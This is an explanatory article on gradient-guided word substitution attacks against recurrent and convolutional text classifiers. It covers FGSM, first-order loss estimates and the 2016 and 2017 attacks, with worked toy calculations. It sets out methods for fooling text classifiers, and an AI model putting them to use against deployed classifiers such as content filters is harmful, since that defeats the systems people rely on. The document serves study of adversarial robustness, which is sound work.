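# Gradient-guided word substitution attacks on recurrent and convolutional text classifiers

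## Text classifiers, word vectors and what a gradient tells an attacker

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed classes, such as film reviews into positive and negative or news items by topic. A word substitution attack replaces a few words of a text so that the classifier gets the class wrong while a human reader would still get it right. The attack is gradient-guided when the attacker chooses the words to replace, or their replacements, by differentiating the classifier's measure of error. Researchers first developed gradient-guided attacks for images and began adapting them to text in 2016. Adapting them is awkward because a derivative describes the effect of a small change in the input, and a word cannot be changed by a small amount, only replaced with another word.

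The attacker wants to change the classifier's label by substituting a few words while keeping the text's meaning the same to a reader. Whether the meaning has stayed the same is hard to measure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that the distance measures used for images help little here, because two texts can each differ from the original by a single word when one substitutes a synonym and the other an antonym. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie". This substitution ought to change the label, so a classifier that changes it has made no error and the attack has failed.

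These are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker uses the classifier's parameters and gradients. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, define white-box access as access to all information about the network, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes the training data. Computing a gradient requires only the architecture and the learned parameters. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, assumed only those in the first attack of this kind on a recurrent text classifier. The attacker changes the input and leaves the trained classifier fixed. White-box access is still a strong assumption, since companies usually keep their parameters to themselves, and NIST studies it mainly to test systems against the worst case. A black-box scoring attack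 assumes only that the attacker can submit texts and see the probabilities the classifier returns.

### From words to class probabilities

A word-level classifier has a fixed vocabulary. The classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked had a vocabulary of 10,000 frequent words plus a single entry for all other words. The most direct way to encode a word is a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the word's position and 0 everywhere else. An embedding layer is a lookup table that replaces this with a much shorter list of numbers, called a word vector or word embedding. Papernot and colleagues used 128 numbers per word. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used 300-number vectors pretrained with the word2vec method on 100 billion words of Google News.

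Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, even if their meanings differ. In Kim's list of neighbours, for example, the word closest to "bad" is "good". An attacker who fills the candidate set (the words allowed in a given position) with near neighbours can therefore pick up opposites along with synonyms. After Kim adjusted the vectors on a sentiment task, "terrible" became the closest word to "bad" and "good" dropped out of the top four.

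The network has to turn a sequence of word vectors into a vector of fixed size. A recurrent network processes the words in order, and at word t it computes a new state from the previous state and the word's vector x_t. The usual choice is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which keeps a second state, the cell state, and uses gates to control how much of it survives each step. Papernot and colleagues averaged the LSTM's states over the whole review (mean pooling). Other designs run one LSTM forwards and one backwards (a BiLSTM) and keep only the final state of each.

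Kim's convolutional network has no running state. It has filters, each a list of weights that spans a window of h neighbouring words. The filter slides along the text and computes for the window that starts at word i

c_i = f(w · x_{i:i+h−1} + b)

where x_{i:i+h−1} is the h word vectors end to end, w the filter's weights, b a constant and f a function that sets negative values to zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). Of all these values the network keeps only the largest. This step is max-over-time pooling, or max-pooling. With 100 filters each for windows of three, four and five words, Kim's network boils any sentence down to 300 numbers.

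In both kinds of network, the last layer then computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are the class probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

### The loss, its gradient and the fast gradient sign method

The loss J measures how wrong the classifier is about a text with a known label. Ebrahimi and colleagues use log-loss, the common choice, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693. With two classes, the predicted label flips once the loss passes 0.693, so an attacker who wants to change the label can try to raise the loss.

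The loss gradient with respect to a word vector is a list of the same length as that vector. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when the corresponding coordinate increases and everything else stays fixed, and together the entries give the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes this gradient. Training ordinarily needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, but Xu and colleagues note that the same procedure gives the derivative with respect to the input. Training a text classifier often involves computing the gradient for word vectors already. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes how error gradients are propagated back through the pooling and convolution layers into the embedding layer to adjust the word vectors. The attacker computes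 the same gradient but uses it to change the text instead. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient at every word of the text.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, for images:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Every input coordinate moves by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. They explain that so crude a step works because many small changes add up. If a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still moves by only ε. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of 0.25 gave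 a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. Text classifiers can also have many inputs. The reviews in Papernot and colleagues' experiment averaged 71 words, with 128 numbers per word, or about 9,000 inputs per review.

Papernot and colleagues point out that FGSM works on a recurrent network if the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Pixel values are close enough to continuous, but word vectors come from a finite vocabulary, so the vector that FGSM produces will almost never match a word.

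### The first-order estimate

The gradient can also score words that do exist. Close to the current vector e_old, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line whose slope is the gradient g. Following that line all the way to another word's vector e_new gives the first-order estimate:

J(new) − J(old) ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

The dot on the right is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same estimate using one-hot vectors, and *OutFlip* (2021) gives that form explicitly for whole-word swaps.

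In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, a positive review contains the word "good", whose vector is (1, 1). The loss gradient at that position is g = (−1, −0.2). Both entries are negative, so decreasing either coordinate raises the loss, and decreasing the first raises it five times as fast as decreasing the second. The vocabulary has four other words.

| Replacement | Vector | Difference from "good" | Distance from "good" | First-order estimate |
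|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (0.8, 0.9) | (−0.2, −0.1) | 0.22 | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 |
| decent | (0.9, 1.3) | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 |
| awful | (−1.5, 0.6) | (−2.5, −0.4) | 2.53 | 2.50 + 0.08 = 2.58 |
| table | (0.5, −3) | (−0.5, −4) | 4.03 | 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30 |

FGSM with ε = 0.1 would move "good" to (0.9, 0.9), for an estimated gain of 0.12, but no word has that vector. An attacker could then look for a real word nearby (a step called projection), or skip FGSM and choose a word from the table.

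The two top-ranked words are useless to an attacker who must preserve the review's meaning. "Awful" ranks first because it reverses the sentiment, as in the good-to-bad case. "Table" ranks second, though it makes no sense in a film review. Most of its score of 1.30 comes from the second coordinate, to which the loss is fairly insensitive, because "table" lies so far from the original word along that coordinate. The estimate multiplies a slope by a displacement, so distant words can score high whatever they mean. Restricting the candidates to words that preserve the meaning leaves "fine" and "decent", which score 0.22 and 0.04.

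Those numbers are also less accurate than they look, even for logistic regression, where the probability depends on a single weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues show that FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation of its size for this kind of model, but the estimate gets only the ordering right. Suppose the toy classifier were a logistic regression that gave the review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The gradient (−1, −0.2) then implies weights of (10, 2). Swapping in "fine" lowers the weighted sum by 2.2, which takes the probability down to about 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.59, against an estimate of 0.22. For "awful" the true rise would be about 23.5, against an estimate of 2.58. The four words keep their order because a lower sum always means a higher loss in this model. But the log-loss curve gets steeper as the sum falls, and the estimate uses only the slope at the start,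 so it gets the sizes wrong.

Even the order can be wrong in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the linear approximation should roughly hold, since designers deliberately make LSTMs and ReLU networks behave in very linear ways so that they train easily. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and the paper measured how densely the boundaries between regions lie along different directions. Inputs and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and there was more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. FGSM still fools networks, so the gradient evidently carries useful information about direction. But the finding is a good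 reason to treat a first-order estimate as a hint about which words to try, especially since a jump from one word to another usually covers a much greater distance than an FGSM step.

### How the gradient reaches each word

Some words get a far larger gradient than others, for reasons that lie in the architecture as much as in the words. A recurrent network contains a loop, and the chain rule cannot go through a loop directly. Papernot and colleagues unfold it: they write the network out once per word, so that a 71-word review becomes a chain of 71 copies with shared weights. For a network that classifies from its last state h_n, the gradient at word t is then a product along the chain (leaving out the LSTM's cell state, which adds a parallel path):

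∂J/∂x_t = ∂J/∂h_n · ∂h_n/∂h_{n−1} · … · ∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t · ∂h_t/∂x_t

If each step back to the previous state shrinks the product by a fifth, about a hundred-thousandth of it remains after fifty steps.

The LSTM's cell state is meant to keep gradients from vanishing, but it only partly succeeds. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, trained BiLSTMs on 500 film reviews and measured the gradient at each position. Without pooling, the gradient fell to the order of 10⁻⁶ towards the middle of the text. With pooling, it was nearly the same at every position, because pooling gives the loss a direct path to the intermediate states. These gradients were measured at the start of training and at the network's states, which are one step away from the word vectors. The imbalance shrinks as training continues, but with only 1,000 training reviews, the unpooled network's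 gradient in the middle of the text was still about 0.005 times that at the end of the text when the network reached 95% accuracy on its training data.

An attacker should take such small gradients seriously, because the unpooled BiLSTM's predictions do depend less on the middle of the text. Maini and colleagues padded reviews with random Wikipedia sentences, and this model performed worse when the padding was at both ends, which left the review in the middle, than when the padding was all at one end. The classifier of Papernot and colleagues used mean pooling, so every word had a short path to the loss.

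Max-pooling in a convolutional network restricts the gradient more severely. Each filter passes on only its highest window score, and the gradient goes back only to that window. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, state that word sequences that are not the highest-scoring window for any filter have no influence on the decision, and words that occur only in such sequences have a gradient of exactly zero. If a filter's highest score is below zero, the ReLU blocks its gradient entirely. Kim's 300 filters can reach at most 1,200 word positions (100 windows each of three, four and five words). That is more than enough for the 19-word sentences in one of his sentiment datasets, but the longest film review in the data of Maini and colleagues has 2,470 words, at least 1,270 of which would have no gradient in Kim's network.

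The estimate can be very good inside a winning window. Jacovi and colleagues split a window's score into one dot product per word. In their model of electronics reviews, one filter gives "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, the sum of 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62. "Invaluable" would contribute 4.19 in place of "perfect", so that swap raises the filter's score by exactly 0.57. They also found that the highest-scoring word sequences in real text scored on average 30% below the highest-scoring sequences possible with any combination of words in the vocabulary. Many words score high in a position where they rarely or never occur alongside other high-scoring words, so training didn't correct their scores. An attacker who follows the gradient without restrictions will probably find many words like "table".

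The first-order estimate is inaccurate when a substitution changes which window scores highest. Suppose a filter's best window scores 3.0 and its second-best 2.5. A substitution that cuts the best window's score to 1.0 lowers the filter's output by 0.5, not 2.0, because the second window now has the highest score. A substitution that lifts the second window's score to 3.5 raises the output by 0.5, but if no other filter has selected that window, the estimate for the swapped word is zero for every replacement in the vocabulary.

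## 2016: the first gradient attack on a recurrent classifier

When Papernot and colleagues turned to text, researchers already had two gradient methods for fooling image classifiers, FGSM and the forward derivative method. Papernot, McDaniel and other co-authors had introduced the second for feed-forward networks, which have no loops, and left recurrent networks for later. The follow-up appeared in 2016 at MILCOM, a military communications conference. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the research, and the film reviews in its main experiment stood in for intelligence reports.

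The 2016 attack on the film-review classifier came before Jia and Liang's 2017 attack, which inserted distracting sentences to fool reading comprehension systems. However, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*, name Jia and Liang as the first to attack neural networks for text.

The forward derivative is the network's Jacobian, a table of partial derivatives with one entry for every pair of input i and output j:

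J[i, j] = ∂f_j / ∂x_i

FGSM differentiates a single number, the loss. The Jacobian has a separate derivative for each class, which helps an attacker who wants a particular wrong label. Papernot and colleagues used only the derivatives for the predicted class, because their classifier had two classes and lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other. The loss gradient would have worked as well. It equals the gradient of the gap between the two class scores multiplied by a negative number, so it gives the same information about direction.

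### Unfolding the loop

The effect of unfolding, or writing the network out once per word, is easiest to see in a miniature network whose state is one number, h_t = tanh(w·h_{t−1} + u·x_t), where tanh is a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the state starts at zero, then after three words it is

h_3 = tanh(w · tanh(w · tanh(u·x_1) + u·x_2) + u·x_3)

This expression has no loop, so the chain rule applies. The slope of tanh is 1 minus its squared output, which gives

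∂h_3/∂x_1 = (1 − h_3²) · w · (1 − h_2²) · w · (1 − h_1²) · u

With invented values w = 0.5, u = 1 and inputs 1, 0 and −1, the three states are 0.76, 0.36 and −0.67. The derivatives of the last state with respect to the three inputs are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.55, so a classifier that used only the last state would be eleven times as sensitive to the third word as to the first. With mean pooling, the classifier uses the average of the three states, whose derivatives are 0.22, 0.37 and 0.18, so it would be slightly more sensitive to the first word than to the third.

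Unfolding was an old technique, and Papernot and colleagues cite papers from 1988 and 1989 on backpropagation in recurrent networks. Their contribution was to attack an unfolded network by differentiating it with respect to its inputs. They wrote the network in Theano, a Python library that derives gradients symbolically, so they didn't have to derive them by hand.

The paper's classifier represents each word as a vector of 128 numbers, so each entry of the Jacobian is itself a vector. For a 71-word review and two classes, the Jacobian contains 71 × 2 × 128 = 18,176 derivatives, half of them for the predicted class. The main text describes these as derivatives of the pooling layer's output, but a footnote says they are derivatives of the logits, the class scores that go into the softmax. The footnote is probably right, because the algorithm selects derivatives by class and a pooling layer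 has no outputs for individual classes.

The footnote gives numerical stability as the reason for using logits. When the softmax assigns a class a probability of 0.9999, a small increase in that class's logit raises the probability by only about a ten-thousandth as much. The logit doesn't flatten out in this way.

Using scores weakens the two-class argument slightly. If a substitution lowers the positive score by 1 and the negative score by 2, the classifier's output becomes more positive even though the positive score fell. This is probably rare. Log-loss training adjusts the weights behind the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, so the scores should mostly move in opposite directions.

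### Choosing a word by matching signs

FGSM would now shift the word vectors, and the shifted vectors would match no words. Papernot and colleagues search the dictionary instead for a word that lies in roughly the right direction. Their algorithm has these steps:

1. Classify the review x and store its label y.
2. Make a copy x*, which the attack will edit.
3. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for as long as the classifier gives x* the label y.
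4. Select a word position i.
5. For every dictionary word z, subtract z's vector from the vector of the word now at position i, and keep only the signs. Choose the word w whose signs are closest to the signs of J_i, the 128 derivatives of the predicted class's score at that position:

   w = argmin over z of ‖sgn(x*_i − z) − sgn(J_i)‖

6. Put w at position i.
7. Return x* once the label has changed.

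The published pseudocode mistakenly puts the norm bars around the whole search, but the intention is clear. Two lists of signs differ by 2 wherever they disagree and by 0 wherever they agree, so step 5 amounts to counting disagreements.

The first-order estimate explains why this lowers the score s of the current class. For a replacement z,

s(new) − s(old) ≈ Σ_k J_k · (z_k − x_k)

where k runs over the 128 coordinates and x is the old word's vector. Suppose x_k − z_k has the same sign as J_k in every coordinate. Then z_k − x_k has the opposite sign, every term of the sum is negative, and the estimated change is −Σ_k |J_k|·|z_k − x_k|. The score has to fall, as far as the linear approximation holds.

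The order of subtraction therefore matters. The paper's algorithm correctly subtracts the new word from the old one, but its prose describes the difference between the new word and the original. A programmer who subtracted in that order would pick words that strengthen the current label. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reuses the rule as a baseline called projected FGSM and also writes the difference as new minus old, against the gradient of the predicted probability.

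The search also has to exclude the original word. Its difference from itself is zero in every coordinate, so under Euclidean distance it would rank above any word whose signs disagree with the gradient's in more than a quarter of the coordinates.

Most words will disagree with the Jacobian's signs in more than a quarter of the 128 coordinates. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible patterns of 128 signs and only 10,000 words in the dictionary. If the signs were independent coin tosses, the best word would agree with the Jacobian in about 85 coordinates, or two thirds. Trained word vectors are not random, so the real figure may well be higher. Every coordinate that disagrees pushes the score up instead of down. Whether the score falls overall depends on the sizes of the terms, which the rule does not use.

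The toy example shows how much this can matter. A positive review contains "good", whose vector is (1, 1), and the loss gradient at that vector is (−1, −0.2). The positive score falls as the loss rises, so the score's derivatives have the signs (+, +). The table adds one more invented entry, "poor", at (−1, 1.1).

| Replacement | "Good" minus replacement | Signs that match | First-order estimate of the rise in loss |
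|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (0.2, 0.1) | 2 of 2 | 0.22 |
| awful | (2.5, 0.4) | 2 of 2 | 2.58 |
| table | (0.5, 4) | 2 of 2 | 1.30 |
| decent | (0.1, −0.3) | 1 of 2 | 0.04 |
| poor | (2, −0.1) | 1 of 2 | 1.98 |

"Fine", "awful" and "table" tie, although the estimate for "awful" is more than ten times the estimate for "fine", and the algorithm has no rule for breaking ties. "Poor" ranks below "fine", despite an estimate nine times as large, because it is a tenth of a unit on the wrong side of "good" in the coordinate that hardly matters. Exact ties for first place are less of a problem with 128 coordinates, but a word that matches 86 signs by tiny margins still ranks above one that matches 85 by large margins.

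FGSM can use only the signs of the gradient because it moves every coordinate by the same amount. That reasoning doesn't apply to word substitution, because the embeddings of two words differ by a lot in some coordinates and by almost nothing in others. Keeping the magnitudes would have added almost no computation, since a dot product takes about as much work as a comparison of signs.

Distance from the original word also has no effect on the choice, so a nearby synonym has no advantage over a distant, unrelated word whose signs match equally well. The rule therefore does not help an attacker preserve the meaning of a review.

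### The result on film reviews

Papernot and colleagues trained their mean-pooled LSTM on a little over 2,000 film reviews and kept 500 for testing. It correctly labelled every training review and 78.21% of the test reviews. They then attacked the training reviews and made the model misclassify all of them by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words.

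The 100% success rate is weak evidence of the attack's strength. The loop stops only when the label changes, with no limit on the number of substitutions and no restriction on the words, so the attacker can rewrite the entire review. The average of 9.18 changes is more informative, but the paper doesn't report how the number varied between reviews. It also doesn't report how many random substitutions would have been needed, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from the gradient. The paper notes that the algorithm inserts words with strongly positive connotations, and someone with a list of such words and no access to the classifier could do the same.

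Testing the attack on training reviews is a further weakness, because a real attacker would normally want to disguise a new text. The paper has no attack figures for the 500 test reviews. It is unclear which way this biases the average. Classifiers tend to be more confident about texts they have memorised, so new reviews might need fewer changes. But the network fits its training set perfectly and gets more than a fifth of new reviews wrong, so it has probably learned many accidental associations between words and labels. A better-trained classifier might have been harder to fool.

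As the pseudocode presents it, the attack needs little computation. The Jacobian is computed on the original review x, not the edited copy x*, so one backward pass would cover the whole attack. Each substitution then needs a search through the dictionary and one forward pass to check the label. However, the gradient goes out of date, so at the ninth substitution the attacker is still using derivatives computed before the first eight. Recomputing the Jacobian after every change would have added about eight backward passes to a typical attack.

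Step 4 doesn't specify how to select the position, and Yang and colleagues read it as a random choice. Replacing a word with a large gradient can lower the score more than replacing one with a tiny gradient, and the Jacobian already shows which words have large gradients. Attacks from 2017 onwards used gradients to rank positions. The average of 9.18 changes therefore probably overstates how many this classifier required.

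In the paper's one example of an attacked review, the original reads "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the classifier labelled the result positive. A human reader would still take the sentence as a complaint, so the classifier made an error, but the sentence is ungrammatical and any reader would notice the odd word. The error is also easy to judge here because only one word changed. After nine insertions of words like "excellent", a reader might reasonably find a review mixed or even favourable, and the new label would no longer be clearly wrong. Papernot and colleagues didn't ask human readers to check.

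Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, later attacked an LSTM with a variant that considers both distance and context. They used the language model GPT-2 and a part-of-speech tagger to pick 20 candidates that fit after the preceding four words. From the candidates within 90 degrees of the direction they had computed, they chose the one closest to the original word. The results were still poor English. In one of their two examples, "really bad" becomes "really fantastic", which reverses the meaning, and a later clause reads "adds this a lovely innovative horror film". They give no success rate for text, so it is unclear whether the filters weakened the attack.

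In *OpenAttack*, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) tested the 2016 attack on unseen text, but against BERT, a large pretrained network with no recurrence. They built a toolkit of 15 attacks and ran them on 1,000 short film-review sentences from a test set, all of which BERT had labelled correctly. Their version of the 2016 attack fooled BERT on 16% of the sentences and changed 24% of the words, while their version of HotFlip fooled it on 47% and changed 8%. The sentences from the 2016 attack were also less fluent. Their perplexity under GPT-2, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, was 908, compared with 333 for HotFlip.

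The 16% result is consistent with the 100% result, because BERT may be harder to fool than an LSTM trained on 2,000 reviews, and the toolkit's programmers had to settle details that the paper left open. But HotFlip was tested on the same classifier and sentences, so BERT's robustness can't explain the gap between the two attacks. Discarding the sizes in step 5 may explain part of it.

### The second experiment and the stated limits

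Papernot and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to turn one sequence of numbers into another, using 100 synthetic pairs of ten-step sequences. They used the network's Jacobian to find inputs that strongly affected chosen output steps and weakly affected the rest. In their example, large changes to two input values shifted two chosen output values, but they left a quantitative evaluation to future work.

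They call the experiments a preliminary validation and say the approach needs testing on other recurrent networks and datasets. They also acknowledge the grammar problem and want future attacks to produce texts that humans cannot distinguish from ordinary ones.

Their last reservation is that the attack requires access to the classifier's parameters. With feed-forward networks, an attacker could already avoid this requirement by submitting inputs to the target, training a substitute network on the labels it returns, and attacking the substitute. Many of the resulting inputs also fool the target. Papernot and colleagues expected that adapting this method to recurrent networks would take further research, and they did not attempt it.

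## 2017: using gradients to find the words that matter

Papernot and colleagues used the gradient to choose replacement words, but didn't specify which words to replace. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) and *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) instead used gradients to find the parts of a text that mattered most to the classifier, and drew the new wording from phrase lists, synonyms and misspellings. Choosing from a list gives the attacker some control over meaning and grammar, which the sign-matching search lacked.

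### Why FGSM garbles characters

Liang and colleagues first tried plain FGSM on a classifier that reads characters instead of words, the convolutional network introduced in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015). The network reads up to 1,014 characters and represents each as a one-hot vector over an alphabet of 70, so its input is a grid of 70,980 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Spaces are not in the alphabet, so each one becomes 70 zeros. FGSM turned the text into gibberish, with letters where the spaces had been.

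The encoding explains most of this. Suppose the attacker adds ε to or subtracts it from every entry, then picks the character with the largest entry at each position. Where the text has a letter, that letter's entry falls from 1 to 1 − ε at worst, and no other entry rises above ε, so the letter stays the same for any ε below 0.5. A space is encoded as 70 zeros, so even a tiny ε makes some of them positive and turns the space into a letter or a symbol. If half the gradient's entries at that position are positive, 35 characters tie for the largest value, and FGSM provides no way to choose between them because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size.

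Raising ε above 0.5 makes things worse, because every letter whose own entry has a negative gradient now also changes. That would be about half the letters if positive and negative signs were equally likely. No value of ε changes only three or four well-chosen letters, and readers can see each change because it replaces one character with another.

### Hot phrases and editing by hand

Liang and colleagues therefore used the sizes of the gradient entries and ignored their signs. They computed the gradient for the training texts of a class and marked the characters with the largest entries as "hot". Words with enough hot characters form hot phrases, and the most frequent ones across the class are its hot training phrases. Applying the same procedure to the text under attack gives its hot sample phrases. The attacker uses the hot training phrases to choose what to insert and the hot sample phrases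 to choose where to edit. Finding the hot training phrases requires the training data as well as the parameters, which is more access than Papernot and colleagues assumed.

The attacker can then edit the text in three ways. Insertion adds a hot training phrase of the desired class near a hot sample phrase, if necessary inside a plausible sentence that states a real or invented fact. Modification misspells a hot sample phrase or replaces some of its characters with similar-looking ones. Removal deletes unnecessary adjectives and adverbs. The attacker can combine all three in one text.

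One of the misspellings is "flim" for "film", which Liang and colleagues checked against the gradient. With one-hot characters the check is easy to write down. Let g₂(i) be the gradient entry for the letter "i" at the word's second position, and so on. The first-order estimate of the rise in loss is then

[g₂(l) − g₂(i)] + [g₃(i) − g₃(l)]

The misspelling changes only four of the 70,980 inputs, so four derivatives are enough. For a word-level classifier, by contrast, "flim" is probably missing from the vocabulary, so the classifier either ignores it or treats it as an unknown word. Any other misspelling of "film" would have the same effect.

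The size of the gradient alone doesn't show whether the existing phrase supports the prediction. Each position in the character grid has 70 gradient entries, and 69 of them belong to characters that are not there. A position can be hot because a "z" there would raise the loss sharply, even if the classifier hardly uses the current letter. Gradient size is still a reasonable hint about where to edit, because it shows where the classifier is sensitive.

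The evidence for the attack consists mostly of examples. Liang and colleagues report 26 attacks on the character-level classifier. For Kim's word-level network they give four worked examples and no overall success rate, so the method's failure rate on it is unknown. They say that crafting one text takes about 15 minutes and "some human efforts". From a study with 23 students, they conclude that the edits are hard to notice and leave the texts as useful as before. That may be true of these texts, but a person who spends 15 minutes on each one can throw out every edit that reads badly. The study therefore tests the editor's skill as well as the method, and it doesn't show how readers would judge texts from an automated version.

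The paper shows that a careful person with gradient information can fool both recurrent and convolutional networks. It also claims that an attacker can push texts into any desired class, but a few dozen examples are not enough to support this. For attackers without gradients, the paper describes a version in which they blank out parts of the text and watch how the classifier's output changes.

### What a word contributes

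Samanta and Mehta automated the whole procedure, which meant defining a word's importance exactly. For a text s with predicted class y, let p(y | s) be the probability that the classifier gives to y, and let s∖w be the text without the word w. If the predicted class stays the same when w is deleted, the word's contribution is the drop in probability:

C(w) = p(y | s) − p(y | s∖w)

If the prediction changes to another class y′, they add the two probabilities instead:

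C(w) = p(y | s) + p(y′ | s∖w)

With two classes, the second formula is the drop in probability plus 1. Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive. If deleting a word lowers that to 0.6, the word contributes 0.3. If deleting a word lowers it to 0.4, the label flips to negative, which now has probability 0.6, and the word contributes 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. The extra 1 ensures that words whose deletion flips the label rank above all others.

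Computing this exactly takes one forward pass for every word, which Samanta and Mehta considered too slow for long reviews. They approximated it with the negative gradient of the loss:

C(w) ≈ −∂J/∂w

Their classifier is a convolutional network, but its input is the number of times each word occurs in the text. The gradient for a word is therefore a single signed number. Deleting one occurrence lowers the count by 1, so the first-order estimate of the resulting rise in loss is −∂J/∂w. Multiplying this by the current probability gives the estimated drop in probability. The current probability is the same for every word in a review, so both estimates rank the review's words in the same order.

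When a classifier uses word vectors, the gradient at each word is a list of numbers, so the attack needs one more step to turn it into a single score. The list's Euclidean norm can be useless as that score, as the logistic regression from the earlier toy example shows. Suppose it adds up a review's word vectors, multiplies the two totals by the weights (10, 2), adds the products and subtracts 6.6. The review contains "good", "film" and "slow", and the classifier gives a 90% probability that it is positive.

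| Word | Vector | Length of gradient | Estimated rise in loss if removed | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 1.02 | 1.20 | 9.70 |
| film | (0.1, 0.1) | 1.02 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| slow | (−0.5, 0.3) | 1.02 | −0.44 | −0.10 |

The gradient g is (−1, −0.2) at every word because the classifier applies the same weights to all of them. Ranking the words by gradient length therefore gives a three-way tie, even though removing "good" flips the label and removing "slow" makes the classifier more confident. The fourth column also uses the word vector x. Removing a word replaces x with zeros, so the first-order estimate of the change is g · (0 − x), or −g · x. As in the earlier example, this estimate ranks the words correctly but gets the sizes of the changes wrong.

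*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) approximates the effect of deleting a word with this dot product, using the gradient of the predicted probability.

Gradient length has the same problem in trained networks. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, scored words by squared gradient length on a convolutional network much like Kim's. The scores beat random choice at finding words whose removal hurt the classifier, but they did not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. In one newsgroup post about space, "ride" was strong evidence against topics other than motorcycles, but gradient length still marked it as relevant to those topics. An attacker who deleted such a word would help the classifier. Samanta and Mehta avoid this problem by using a signed gradient.

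A score that keeps the gradient's sign and includes the word vector is still a first-order approximation. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that the gradient multiplied by the input is the first term of a series, while the effect of setting a feature to zero also includes that feature's higher-order terms. Those terms can account for the whole effect, as in an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. If the input is on the flat part, its gradient is zero, but removing it returns the output to 0. A word that pushes a classifier well past the point of certainty can look unimportant for the same reason.

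For networks that process words in order, setting a word's vector to zero is also not quite the same as deleting the word. Deletion brings the neighbouring words together, so Kim's filters cover windows that did not exist before, and no derivative at the deleted word accounts for this change.

Even a perfect approximation to deletion would be an imperfect guide to attack. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that deletion measures a feature's contribution only to the complete input. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word may change little because the other is still there, while deleting both flips the label. The scores also change as the text is edited. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from a question and recalculated the deletion scores each time. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important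 word to the least important after a single removal. Samanta and Mehta rank the words only once, before the first edit, so their ranking can also go out of date.

### Synonyms, typos and genre keywords

After ranking the words, the algorithm works down the list and edits one word at a time until the label changes. Samanta and Mehta fill each word's candidate set, which they call a candidate pool, from three sources, including synonyms and typos. Synonyms of "good" include "nice" and "decent". Typos qualify only if they are real words, such as "god" or "goods", because a spell checker would catch the others.

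Unusually, the attack uses genre keywords, which suggest different sentiments in different genres. Samanta and Mehta give the example of "hilarious", which is praise for a comedy but criticism of a horror film. A classifier that isn't given the genre learns only the word's overall association with sentiment. To attack a negative review, the algorithm looks for words that are common in positive reviews overall but also common in negative reviews of that genre. Calling a bad horror film "hilarious" should make the classifier rate the review more positively without misleading a human reader.

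The edit depends on parts of speech:

1. If the word is an adverb and its contribution is "considerably high", delete it. The paper gives no threshold.
2. Otherwise, take the candidate with the lowest contribution to the current class. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate an adverb, insert the candidate in front of it.
3. Otherwise, replace the word with the candidate. A genre keyword must be the same part of speech as the original, and if it isn't, the algorithm tries the next best candidate.

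The gradient therefore also helps choose the replacement word, but only from the candidate set. This takes little computation because the input is a set of word counts with an entry for every word in the vocabulary, including words that don't appear in the review. The backward pass that ranks the review's own words also scores all the candidates.

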